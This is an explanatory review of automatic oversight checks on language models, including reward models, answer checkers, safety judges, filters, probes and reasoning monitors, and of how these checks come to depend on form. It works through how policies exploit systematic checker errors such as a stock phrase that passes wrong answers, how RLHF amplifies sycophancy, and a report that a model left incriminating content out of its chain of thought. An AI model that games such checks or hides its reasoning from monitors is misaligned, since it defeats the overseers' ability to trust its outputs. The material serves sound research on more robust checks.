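# Form-Level and Meaning-Level Checks in AI Oversight

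## What it means for a check to read form or meaning

Developers of large language models depend on automatic checks because the models write far more than people can read. A check is any automatic procedure that scores, accepts, rejects or flags a model's input, output, written reasoning or internal state. Its results can determine which behaviour a model learns in training, which model ranks higher in a benchmark, or whether a user of a product gets a reply. All three uses depend on the check responding to what a text says or does, but many checks respond at least in part to how the text looks, including its length, layout, vocabulary or a stock phrase at the start.

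### The checks and what they read

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, labeled to show which is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(s(A) − s(B)), where s is the score and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. The score then serves as the reward for the policy, which is the model being trained, treated as a distribution over possible responses.

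A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the question and the steps so far. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) covers two designs. One estimates the chance of eventual success, so the last step's score serves as the score for the whole solution. The other looks for the first error, so it uses the lowest step score instead. Developers use the scores to train policies and to guide a model's search while it works on a problem.

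An answer checker compares a response with a reference answer or a test that its builders already trust. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes programs that extract the final answer and match it against the reference, programs that run the response (for example, code that must pass unit tests), and language models that judge the response against the reference. The verdict is usually 1 or 0, and it serves as the reward in training.

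A safety judge is a model that labels another model's behavior as safe or unsafe, usually to produce a benchmark score. Model rankings and deployment decisions depend on these labels. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studies judges that receive a record of an AI agent's actions and a written set of safety rules.

Content filters block or flag requests and replies in live traffic. A guard model is a language model trained to act as a content filter. Filters differ in what they take as input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes versions at Anthropic that take the user's request, the model's reply alone, or the reply together with the request.

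An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe can also decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a slower language model.

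A reasoning monitor is a model that looks for signs of misbehaviour in another model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company monitors full records of the model's internal use, including its chains of thought. It has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use that involves tools.

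### Form and meaning

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines form and meaning for language-model judges in a way that fits all of these checks. Under a fixed criterion, such as "the answer is correct" or "the reply is safe", every text has a right verdict, whatever the check returns. Form is what can change in a text without changing what it says or does, and so without changing the right verdict. It includes length, layout, word choice and tone. Meaning is the part of the text that the right verdict depends on.

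The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes a text's meaning or only its form. Changing "some" to "all" can make a well-supported claim false, while a writer can reword a whole paragraph without changing any of its claims.

A check's criterion has to be precise. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions and found 24 that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. A check that compares only final answers will pass all 24, which is right if the criterion is a correct answer but wrong if it is a sound argument.

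A form-level check gives a verdict that depends on the text's form, even if its builders meant it to track something else. The verdict of a meaning-level check depends on what the text says or does, and doesn't change when only the form changes. The distinction is a matter of degree. A mathematics checker that compares strings of characters handles many answers correctly but may still reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", an example from Gupta and Joshi.

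### Two tests

A same-meaning test changes the form of a text but not its meaning, and records whether the verdict wrongly changes. A changed-meaning test records whether the verdict wrongly stays the same when the meaning changes and the form is kept as close as possible. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted both from software testing, calling them the "invariance test" and the "directional expectation test". One advantage is that nobody has to label each text, because the tests compare two verdicts. For changed-meaning tests, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small edits that change the correct label. They called adversarial examples almost the opposite method, because those change the model's decision while the correct label stays the same.

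Neither test is enough alone. A check that returns "pass" for every text is perfect on same-meaning pairs, because changing the layout never changes its verdict, but it misses every change of meaning. A check that reverses its verdict after any edit catches every change of meaning but fails on every same-meaning pair.

Chen and colleagues report a check's results as (S, R), where S is the share of same-meaning pairs on which the verdict stays the same and R is the share of changed-meaning pairs on which it changes. The constant check scores (1, 0) and the erratic one (0, 1). Averaging S and R gives both checks 0.5, even though neither takes any account of what the text says. Chen and colleagues also prove that S puts no limit on R, since a check can be constructed for any two values between 0 and 1. No amount of evidence that a check ignores length and layout therefore shows whether it notices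 a false statement. Weng and colleagues similarly point out that a safety judge that ignored the safety rules would score perfectly on any test that only rewords them.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer has a check that passes or fails short factual answers. One answer is "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level." Its same-meaning partner puts the same fact in a bullet point under a heading. Its changed-meaning partner is "Water boils at 80 °C at sea level." The developer builds 100 pairs of each kind. The verdict stays the same on 82 of the same-meaning pairs and changes on 65 of the changed-meaning pairs, so S is 0.82 and R is 0.65.

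The 18 changed verdicts measure how much the check depends on form. Both texts in each pair should get the same verdict, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Some of the 18 may be noise, though, because a language model can return different verdicts on the same input. Weng and colleagues account for this by rerunning identical inputs and subtracting the changes that occur anyway. If reruns of the developer's check changed 4 verdicts in 100, form would account for about 14 of the 18. A developer can make the check ignore form, either by converting every text to one layout before the check reads it or by training the check. Srivastava and colleagues train with pairs of superficially different answers labeled "tie".

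The 35 measure blindness to meaning. One text in each pair should pass and the other should fail, so a check that gives both the same verdict is again wrong about one of them. This number doesn't show why the check fails. The check may rely so heavily on form that it gives two texts of the same form the same verdict, or it may not know that water does not boil at 80 °C. Training it to ignore bullet points would not teach it to tell 80 from 100. For that, it needs either training pairs that differ in a real quality such as accuracy, which Srivastava and colleagues also generate, or access to the facts through a reference answer or a test it can run.

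The check may also have made mistakes on the remaining pairs. In some of the 82 same-meaning pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the check may have been wrong about both texts. In some of the 65 changed-meaning pairs where the verdict changed, the check may have changed it in the wrong direction, failing 100 °C and passing 80 °C. A careful tester therefore also records the direction of each change.

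Improving one number can also worsen the other. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks can be both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) then found that defences against excessive sensitivity made the insensitivity worse. The developer in the example could produce an extreme case of this without retraining. If the check compares a score with a pass mark, lowering the mark until everything passes changes the 18 to 0 and the 35 to 100. For this reason, Chen and colleagues compare the R of different judges only at matched values of S.

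### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

Researchers have no common terms for the two ways a check can err. Gupta and Joshi, writing about answer checkers, use "false positive" for an incorrect response that the checker rewards. Kramár and colleagues, writing about a filter, use it for a harmless request that the probe flags. "Positive" means correct in the first usage and harmful in the second, so the same phrase names opposite mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues, writing about reasoning monitors, follow the filter usage and apply the phrase to sound solutions that the monitor flags. The terms "wrong acceptance" and "wrong rejection" avoid this ambiguity.

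| What happens | Term used here | Usual term for answer checkers | Usual term for filters, probes and monitors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The check passes or rewards a text it should not | Wrong acceptance | False positive | False negative |
| The check fails or flags a text it should pass | Wrong rejection | False negative | False positive |

When a check depends on form, reformatting an answer can make the check reject a correct one (a wrong rejection) or accept a false one (a wrong acceptance). The consequences depend on where the check is used. In training, a wrong acceptance rewards the policy for a bad response, and a wrong rejection withholds reward for a good one. In a product, a wrong acceptance lets something harmful through. Wrong rejections affect ordinary users, and even a low rate affects many of them because most traffic is harmless. Kramár and colleagues give flags on harmless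 traffic the heaviest weight when they set their probe's threshold.

### Where the distinction is hard to draw

Sometimes form is the requirement. A program that receives a model's output may need valid JSON, a data format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks, so a check should reject output with a missing bracket. Tone can also be a requirement. Chen and colleagues note that putting a sentence into a more neutral register changes the correct verdict when the criterion is tone, but not when the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence. The same edit can therefore belong in the same-meaning set for one check and the changed-meaning set for another, so testers have to decide on the criterion before they sort their edits.

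Other rewordings look neutral but change the meaning. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cites work in which a significant share of supposedly label-preserving edits either changed the correct label or left human raters in disagreement about it. Chen and colleagues had planned to use added hedges as a harmless control, but dropped them because "may improve" commits a writer to less than "improves". Their generator also padded sentences with phrases like "as is well known", which add a claim that wasn't in the evidence. In a first batch of 46 padded pairs, most annotators thought the claim had changed in 31. After the researchers screened out such phrases automatically, the number fell to 5. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing a thing more precisely changed the claim. One thought it did in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought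 so.

This matters for any count like the 18 in the example. If 6 of those 18 rewordings changed the correct verdict, the check was right to change its verdict on those 6, and the error was in the test. Using a language model to decide which edits preserve meaning doesn't remove the difficulty, since the model may make the same mistakes as the check. Chen and colleagues leave the decision to human annotators. Weng and colleagues have three people compare each rewritten set of safety rules with the original on six points, including how strongly a rule binds and what exceptions it allows. By that comparison, "must not" can be replaced with "is prohibited from" but not with the weaker "should avoid".

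Meaning can also depend on context that the check never receives. Tiwari and colleagues take a worked solution and attach it to a different question. The solution's wording is unchanged, but it no longer answers the question, and a check that received only the solution could not detect the mismatch. Filters have a similar problem, because a reply can look harmless on its own but be harmful as an answer to the request that prompted it. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate readings of request and reply with a classifier that reads each reply alongside its request.

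A reasoning monitor may lack context because the model never wrote it down. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, and treats it as depending on the monitored model as much as on the monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists conditions that must hold for a monitor's reading skill to be useful: the model must need written reasoning for complex work, write it in language people can read, and write reasoning that matches the computation behind its answer. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Even a monitor that understood every sentence of that reasoning would miss whatever the model left out.

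## Why checks come to depend on form, in theory

Developers rarely intend a check to depend on form. A learned check comes to depend on form when form happens to predict the right verdict in its training data. A hand-written check depends on form when its author tests for something easier to compute, such as an exact string match, instead of the property that matters. Theory can explain how this dependence arises and how training then increases it.

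### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the locations.

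A network could classify those training pictures correctly using at least three rules, based on the object's shape, its location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data marks shape as the intended rule. Testing on more pictures from the same source can't show which rule the network uses, because all three give the right answer there.

Geirhos and colleagues give several reasons why training so often produces shortcuts. Once a classifier has found one simple predictor that works, learning others does little to improve its score on the usual training objective. The usual optimization methods also favor simple functions. Larger datasets seldom help, because they tend to contain the same coincidences. For example, one classifier appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had largely learned to recognize the hospital, from cues such as a metal token in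 the scan. More scans from the same hospitals would only have reinforced that rule.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found the same thing in language. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. But the same rule gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words and doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge. In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it, so the rule was right about 89% of the time it applied. Even the 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contained a negation, and a model could handle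 those with a second shortcut based on words like "not".

McCoy and colleagues then ran, in effect, a changed-meaning test, using sentence pairs on which the overlap rule fails. Four models that scored well on the ordinary test got less than 10% of these pairs right in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest of them, scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped. Earlier work suggested that it could tell subjects from objects, but its training data apparently did little to make it use that ability. Adding pairs that break the overlap rule to the training data reduced the problem.

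These models are small by current standards, and the experiment can't show how often a modern judge makes this mistake. But the incentive to rely on form is more general, because a model loses little accuracy by relying on a feature of form that gives the right label nine times in ten.

### What preference data leave open

For reward models, the ambiguity can be written down exactly. Developers train them with the σ formula, which is called the Bradley–Terry model after two statisticians. It makes the odds that answer A beats answer B equal to exp(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward, so only the difference between the two rewards matters. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a question therefore changes none of the probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best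 either.

A more serious ambiguity is why an answer gets a high reward. Suppose that in every training pair, one answer is accurate and formatted as a list, while the other is inaccurate and in plain prose. If raters choose the accurate list 80% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A reward model can attribute all of that gap to accuracy, all of it to the list format, or split it in any proportion, and still fit the data perfectly. These models differ only on pairs missing from the data, such as an accurate answer in prose against an inaccurate list. For that pair, the model predicts that raters will choose the accurate answer 80% of the time if it attributes the whole gap to accuracy, but 20% if it attributes the whole gap to the list format.

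Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that the effects of perfectly correlated features can't be disentangled, and that separating the effects of strongly but imperfectly correlated features takes a lot of data. The paper tests the second case by varying the correlation between two real qualities, truthfulness and instruction-following, in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the two qualities favored different responses fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary accuracy test, which uses pairs like those in training, would have missed most of the damage. Correlation between these qualities is not unusual, since it is 0.63 in the full dataset from which the experiment drew.

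Part of the problem is the label. The training objective uses which answer won but has no term for which quality decided it, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes. Raters may also not have looked closely at the answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what raters value from how much attention they paid and what they choose by default. Neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind resolves this.

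The choice of pairs matters too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if every losing answer is obviously bad, a reward model may learn preferences about format and nothing about subtle truthfulness.

Statistics can be used to subtract the effect of form afterwards, but if lists really do accompany better answers, subtracting everything that varies with lists also subtracts some of the quality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) studies crowd judgments of creative writing and controls for 70 features that it treats as spurious, such as very short paragraphs and the number of dialogue punctuation marks. It describes the resulting estimates as conservative because these controls can also remove some of the quality.

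### How training enlarges a small preference

A mild preference for lists in a reward model might seem to matter little. Its effect depends on how hard the developer optimizes against it. Developers usually train the policy to maximize the reward minus a penalty, which is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution:

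π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the question, y is a response, π_ref is the reference policy and π* is the best policy under the penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that answers differ only in whether they use a list, that lists win 65% of comparisons, and that the reference policy uses lists 20% of the time. The learned reward gap is ln(0.65/0.35), about 0.62. The reference policy's odds of using a list are 0.25, and training multiplies those odds by exp(0.62/β).

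| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.86 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 488 | 99% |

At β = 1, the multiplier equals the raters' odds, 65 to 35. At 0.5 it is those odds squared, and at 0.1 it is those odds raised to the tenth power. The last policy in the table almost never writes a plain answer, even though raters would still choose one in 35% of comparisons.

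The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives the same multiplier for any distortion that raters introduce. A shift of Δr in the learned reward multiplies the relative odds of two responses by exp(Δr/β).

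*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this amplification happens. The paper studies agreement with a user's false belief, which is a matter of meaning, but its theorems cover any property of a response. Under light optimization, a property becomes more common if responses that have it earn a higher average reward than responses that lack it. The absolute change is small if the policy almost always or almost never shows the property initially. In the list example at β = 0.5, a policy that uses lists in 1% of its answers before optimization uses them in about 3% afterward.

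Lists can win most comparisons with plain answers and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten lists beat a plain answer 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth scramble the order of the steps and win only 1% of the time. Lists still win 54% of comparisons overall, but the rare heavy losses lower their average reward more than the many narrow wins raise it, leaving it slightly below that of plain answers. Very light optimization therefore makes lists a little rarer. Strong optimization makes them more common, because it removes the scrambled lists and greatly increases the share of good ones. At β = 0.1, the policy goes from 20% lists to 93%.

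A reward model can also affect a system's output without any training, when the system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so if lists score even slightly higher and nothing else differs, the system returns a list whenever it has written one. If each answer has a 20% chance of being a list, the system returns a list 59% of the time for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16.

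Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect on real reward models. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that agreed earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

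Optimization can also take a policy away from the data on which its reward model was accurate. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this when the data contained distracting features that had no causal effect on the preferences. Policies trained on the misidentified rewards scored high on the learned reward and low on the true reward.

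### Errors in answer checkers

An answer checker usually returns 1 or 0, so a simpler model applies. Let a be its wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes, and b its wrong-rejection rate, the share of right answers that it fails. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that passes everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so J = 0, and it gives training nothing to work with.

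*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO, a common training method in which the policy writes several answers to one question and training favors those that score above the group's average. The paper assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Wrong answers then die out if J is above 0, spread if it is below 0, and show no systematic trend at exactly 0. In this analysis, as long as J is above 0, errors slow learning but don't change its end result. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

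By contrast, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi argue that this needn't conflict with the earlier result, since that one holds without a KL penalty. The formula for the best policy shows why the penalty matters. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, a perfect checker multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), and a noisy one by exp(J/β). At β = 0.5, a policy that starts out right 20% of the time ends at 65% with a perfect checker and at 40% with J = 0.5. Longer training won't close that gap, because the penalized objective with the noisy checker is highest at 40%.

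J also doesn't distinguish wrong rejections from wrong acceptances. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' code experiments, final accuracy was 20.8% with a clean checker. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when the errors were mostly wrong rejections and 14.6% when they were mostly wrong acceptances.

### The same error rate with two outcomes

All of this assumes that errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, among answers that are equally right or wrong, it doesn't depend on the question or the wording. Its rate then stays constant however the policy changes. A systematic error depends on the question or the response, for example on a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic error exploitable if it accepts wrong answers and the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A wrong entry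 in an answer key is systematic because it misjudges the same question every time, but it isn't exploitable because the policy can't carry it over to other questions.

A check based on form makes systematic errors almost by definition, and the policy controls the form of what it writes. In an invented example, a policy gets 2% of hard questions right. Its checker passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.9.

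If the 10% are random, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.1, whatever kind of mistake it makes, and a right answer gets 1. The errors therefore shrink the gap in reward between right and wrong answers by only a tenth. With β = 0.1, the formula above still gives a best policy that is right more than 99% of the time.

Now suppose the checker passes every right answer and also any answer that contains one stock phrase, which appears in 10% of the policy's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The wrong-acceptance rate is still 10% and J is still 0.9. Before training, the checker passes 11.8% of all answers: the 2% that are right and another 9.8% that are wrong but contain the phrase. Training multiplies the shares of both groups by the same factor, and the rejected answers almost disappear. The best policy under the same penalty is therefore right about 17% of the time, and about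 83% of its answers are wrong ones with the phrase. The checker now passes nearly every wrong answer, so J has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.

GRPO without a penalty could do worse. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of right answer compete, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest. If this also holds when the checker accepts a kind of wrong answer, the phrase would crowd out right answers, since it starts out almost five times as common. Their analysis doesn't cover this case, and Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of exploitable errors as the field's largest gap. Experiments with planted triggers do support the view that the error rate before training poorly predicts the outcome.

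Systematic wrong rejections are usually less dangerous. If a checker rejects correct answers in one notation, the policy can switch to another and keep learning, though with some delay and a habit that is useful only for passing the checker. If the checker rejects every answer in a subject, the policy cannot avoid the error and learns nothing in that subject.

### Rice's theorem and checks on programs

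A program's form and meaning can be defined precisely as its code and its behavior. A meaning-level check should give the same verdict on two programs that behave identically, even if every line of their code differs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits such checks. If a property depends only on a program's behavior, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has that property.

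No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "yes". Given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P, discards whatever P prints, and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" if and only if P finishes. A procedure that could decide whether programs print "yes" could therefore also decide whether any given program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

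This means that no oversight filter can give a correct pass or fail verdict on the behavior of every possible program. People can still prove things about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that adds two numbers and stops is harmless in most respects. A developer can also build a check that passes only programs for which it has a proof. Such a check never accepts a program that lacks the proved property, but it rejects good programs for which nobody has found a proof. The proved property also has to be the right one. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, and that the statement may still fail to express the intended problem.

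The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited time and memory. If a program must stop after a thousand steps on a given input, a check can run it. A language model with bounded input and output is also finite, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test in practice.

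Rice's theorem is about what programs compute, so it also does not apply to questions about prose, such as whether an essay's argument is sound or a reply is dangerous. It is therefore no reason to give up on meaning-level checks in general, and it does not explain why a reward model would prefer lists.

### What sets the size of the effect

The formulas turn assumptions about a check into predictions about a policy, but the assumptions have to come from elsewhere. The 65% in the list example is invented. Even if a developer found that figure in real preference data, they wouldn't know how much of it came from the lists and how much from better content in the answers that used them.

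Shapira and colleagues also idealize the optimization by assuming unlimited preference data and exact maximization of the objective. In one training run, Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02. With that β and a reward gap of 0.62, the formula would multiply the odds of a list by more than 20 trillion. Their run lasted 600 steps, and the formula does not show how close a run of that length gets to the predicted end point.

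The predictions also depend heavily on the missing numbers. If raters preferred lists as such 52% of the time instead of 65%, the policy in the example would end up using lists in 36% of its answers at β = 0.1, instead of 99%. Only same-meaning tests on real reward models can show which figure is closer to the truth.

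## Paired-text tests of reward models and answer checkers

Reward models often favor long answers, a problem Shen, Zheng and colleagues described in 2023. In 2024, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found correlations between length and the labels in preference datasets, and Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto published a version of AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of chatbots, that adjusts for answer length. A paired test can separate the effect of length from the effect of better content, which a correlation can't.

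A paired-text test is only as reliable as its standard for the right verdict. For open-ended answers, testers have to ask people to judge. In mathematics, they can use the known answer, and some rewrites of a formula require no human judgment.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can build pairs by asking a language model to rewrite an answer with more of some feature and change nothing else. Language models also fix typos and adjust the tone, though, so the score may change for reasons unrelated to the feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting twice. The second rewrite reverses the change, and the test compares the two rewrites rather than using the original. Both texts have then been through the rewriter, so its unrelated edits affect both.

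The researchers tested the double rewrite on film reviews, using a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. A reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing those two texts would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and it also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from the single rewrite and from a plain comparison of average scores became increasingly wrong.

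Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel under two assumptions. The rewriter's side changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must affect the score separately from the feature. The first assumption is plausible for typos but less so for length, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one.

When applied to leading reward models of the time, the double-rewrite method showed a much smaller effect of length than a comparison of averages did. The paper concludes that "length bias" might be mainly an artifact of comparing averages. The NCSOFT reward model was designed to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. By the double-rewrite measure, its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

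### Five features and human votes

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They collected 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The two rewrites formed the pair. Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored both texts.

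Length, structure and jargon are matters of form. Vagueness and flattery are only partly so, since a vague rewrite drops specific claims and a flattering one adds the claim that the user is right. Even length is hard to change without changing the content. In the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress, while the long version adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a point about cortisol.

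Three people then voted on each pair, and the majority set the standard. Let Δs be the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it. The skew is the share of the N pairs on which the reward model favors the version with the feature:

Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δs > 0].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model's choice differs from the majority's:

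Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δs > 0] − 1[majority prefers the version with the feature] |.

The reward models chose the longer answer on 60.1% of pairs and people chose it on 33.7%, so they must have disagreed on at least 26.4% of the pairs. A model that chose the longer answer as often as people did could still disagree with them by choosing it on different pairs.

Averaged over all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The models chose the version with more jargon on 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it on only 20.9%.

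Structure gave the highest skew and the least disagreement. The reward models chose the structured answer on 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and disagreement was only about 15%. The skew alone therefore doesn't show that the models' choices depended on layout instead of content. A preference for a form is not an error in itself, because a list can make the same facts easier to use. If users want that, the reward model should give some credit for it.

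The low disagreement is still weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. Two judges who each choose lists 89.5% of the time, and pick their exceptions at random, would disagree on about 19% of pairs. The models did only slightly better, so they were not much good at identifying the cases where people wanted prose. The paper's appendix also repeats the instruction for removing flattery where it should give the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error, but if the experiment used that instruction, the structure pairs didn't differ in the intended way.

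The human votes used as the standard are noisy too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement rates of 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or a little less if they could also choose "tie". The majority vote on any one length pair is therefore weak evidence of which answer people prefer, although the overall tendency toward shorter answers is clearer. A model that always chose the shorter answer would match that tendency and still disagree with the majority on 33.7% of length pairs. Some of the 39.4% is probably disagreement that no reward model could remove. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but three of the researchers cast those votes themselves because the questions needed expertise.

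When used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer on roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. People chose it on about 50%, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

### The trace to training data and a repair

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

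These imbalances fit the theory of shortcuts but don't prove it, since nobody retrained the models on balanced data to see whether the preference disappeared. A larger imbalance also didn't mean more disagreement with people. Structure had the larger imbalance but the least disagreement, while jargon had a slight imbalance and disagreement above 50%. One reason may be that people's preferences depended on the setting. In the training data, they chose answers with jargon slightly more often than not, perhaps because those answers were better in other ways, but they mostly rejected jargon when the rewriting isolated it.

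To repair the reward models, the researchers trained them further on 500 to 1,000 counterexamples per feature. They made each counterexample by taking a training pair in which neither answer had the feature and using GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between their skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

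Most of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.7 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. These are the only two changes whose 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Disagreement fell by 3.4 points for length and rose by 4.7 for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, but changes of that size could be chance. A rise for structure would make sense, because the new pairs always put the list on the losing side and so teach the model that lists are bad. People like lists, so this training can move the model away from its users' preferences. The "tie" pairs of Srivastava and colleagues would instead teach the model that lists make no difference, which also doesn't match these voters' preferences.

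### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A model can prefer the same answer as people do, but for different reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using language models as judges that compare two answers and write down their reasons. They used 1,000 comparisons that human experts had explained. GPT-5 split each explanation into three to seven separate points, and each judge had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as its top five. Another language model then matched the judge's reasons to the experts' points. Each reason could match only one point, and a partial match earned partial credit. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the experts' points that a judge recovered.

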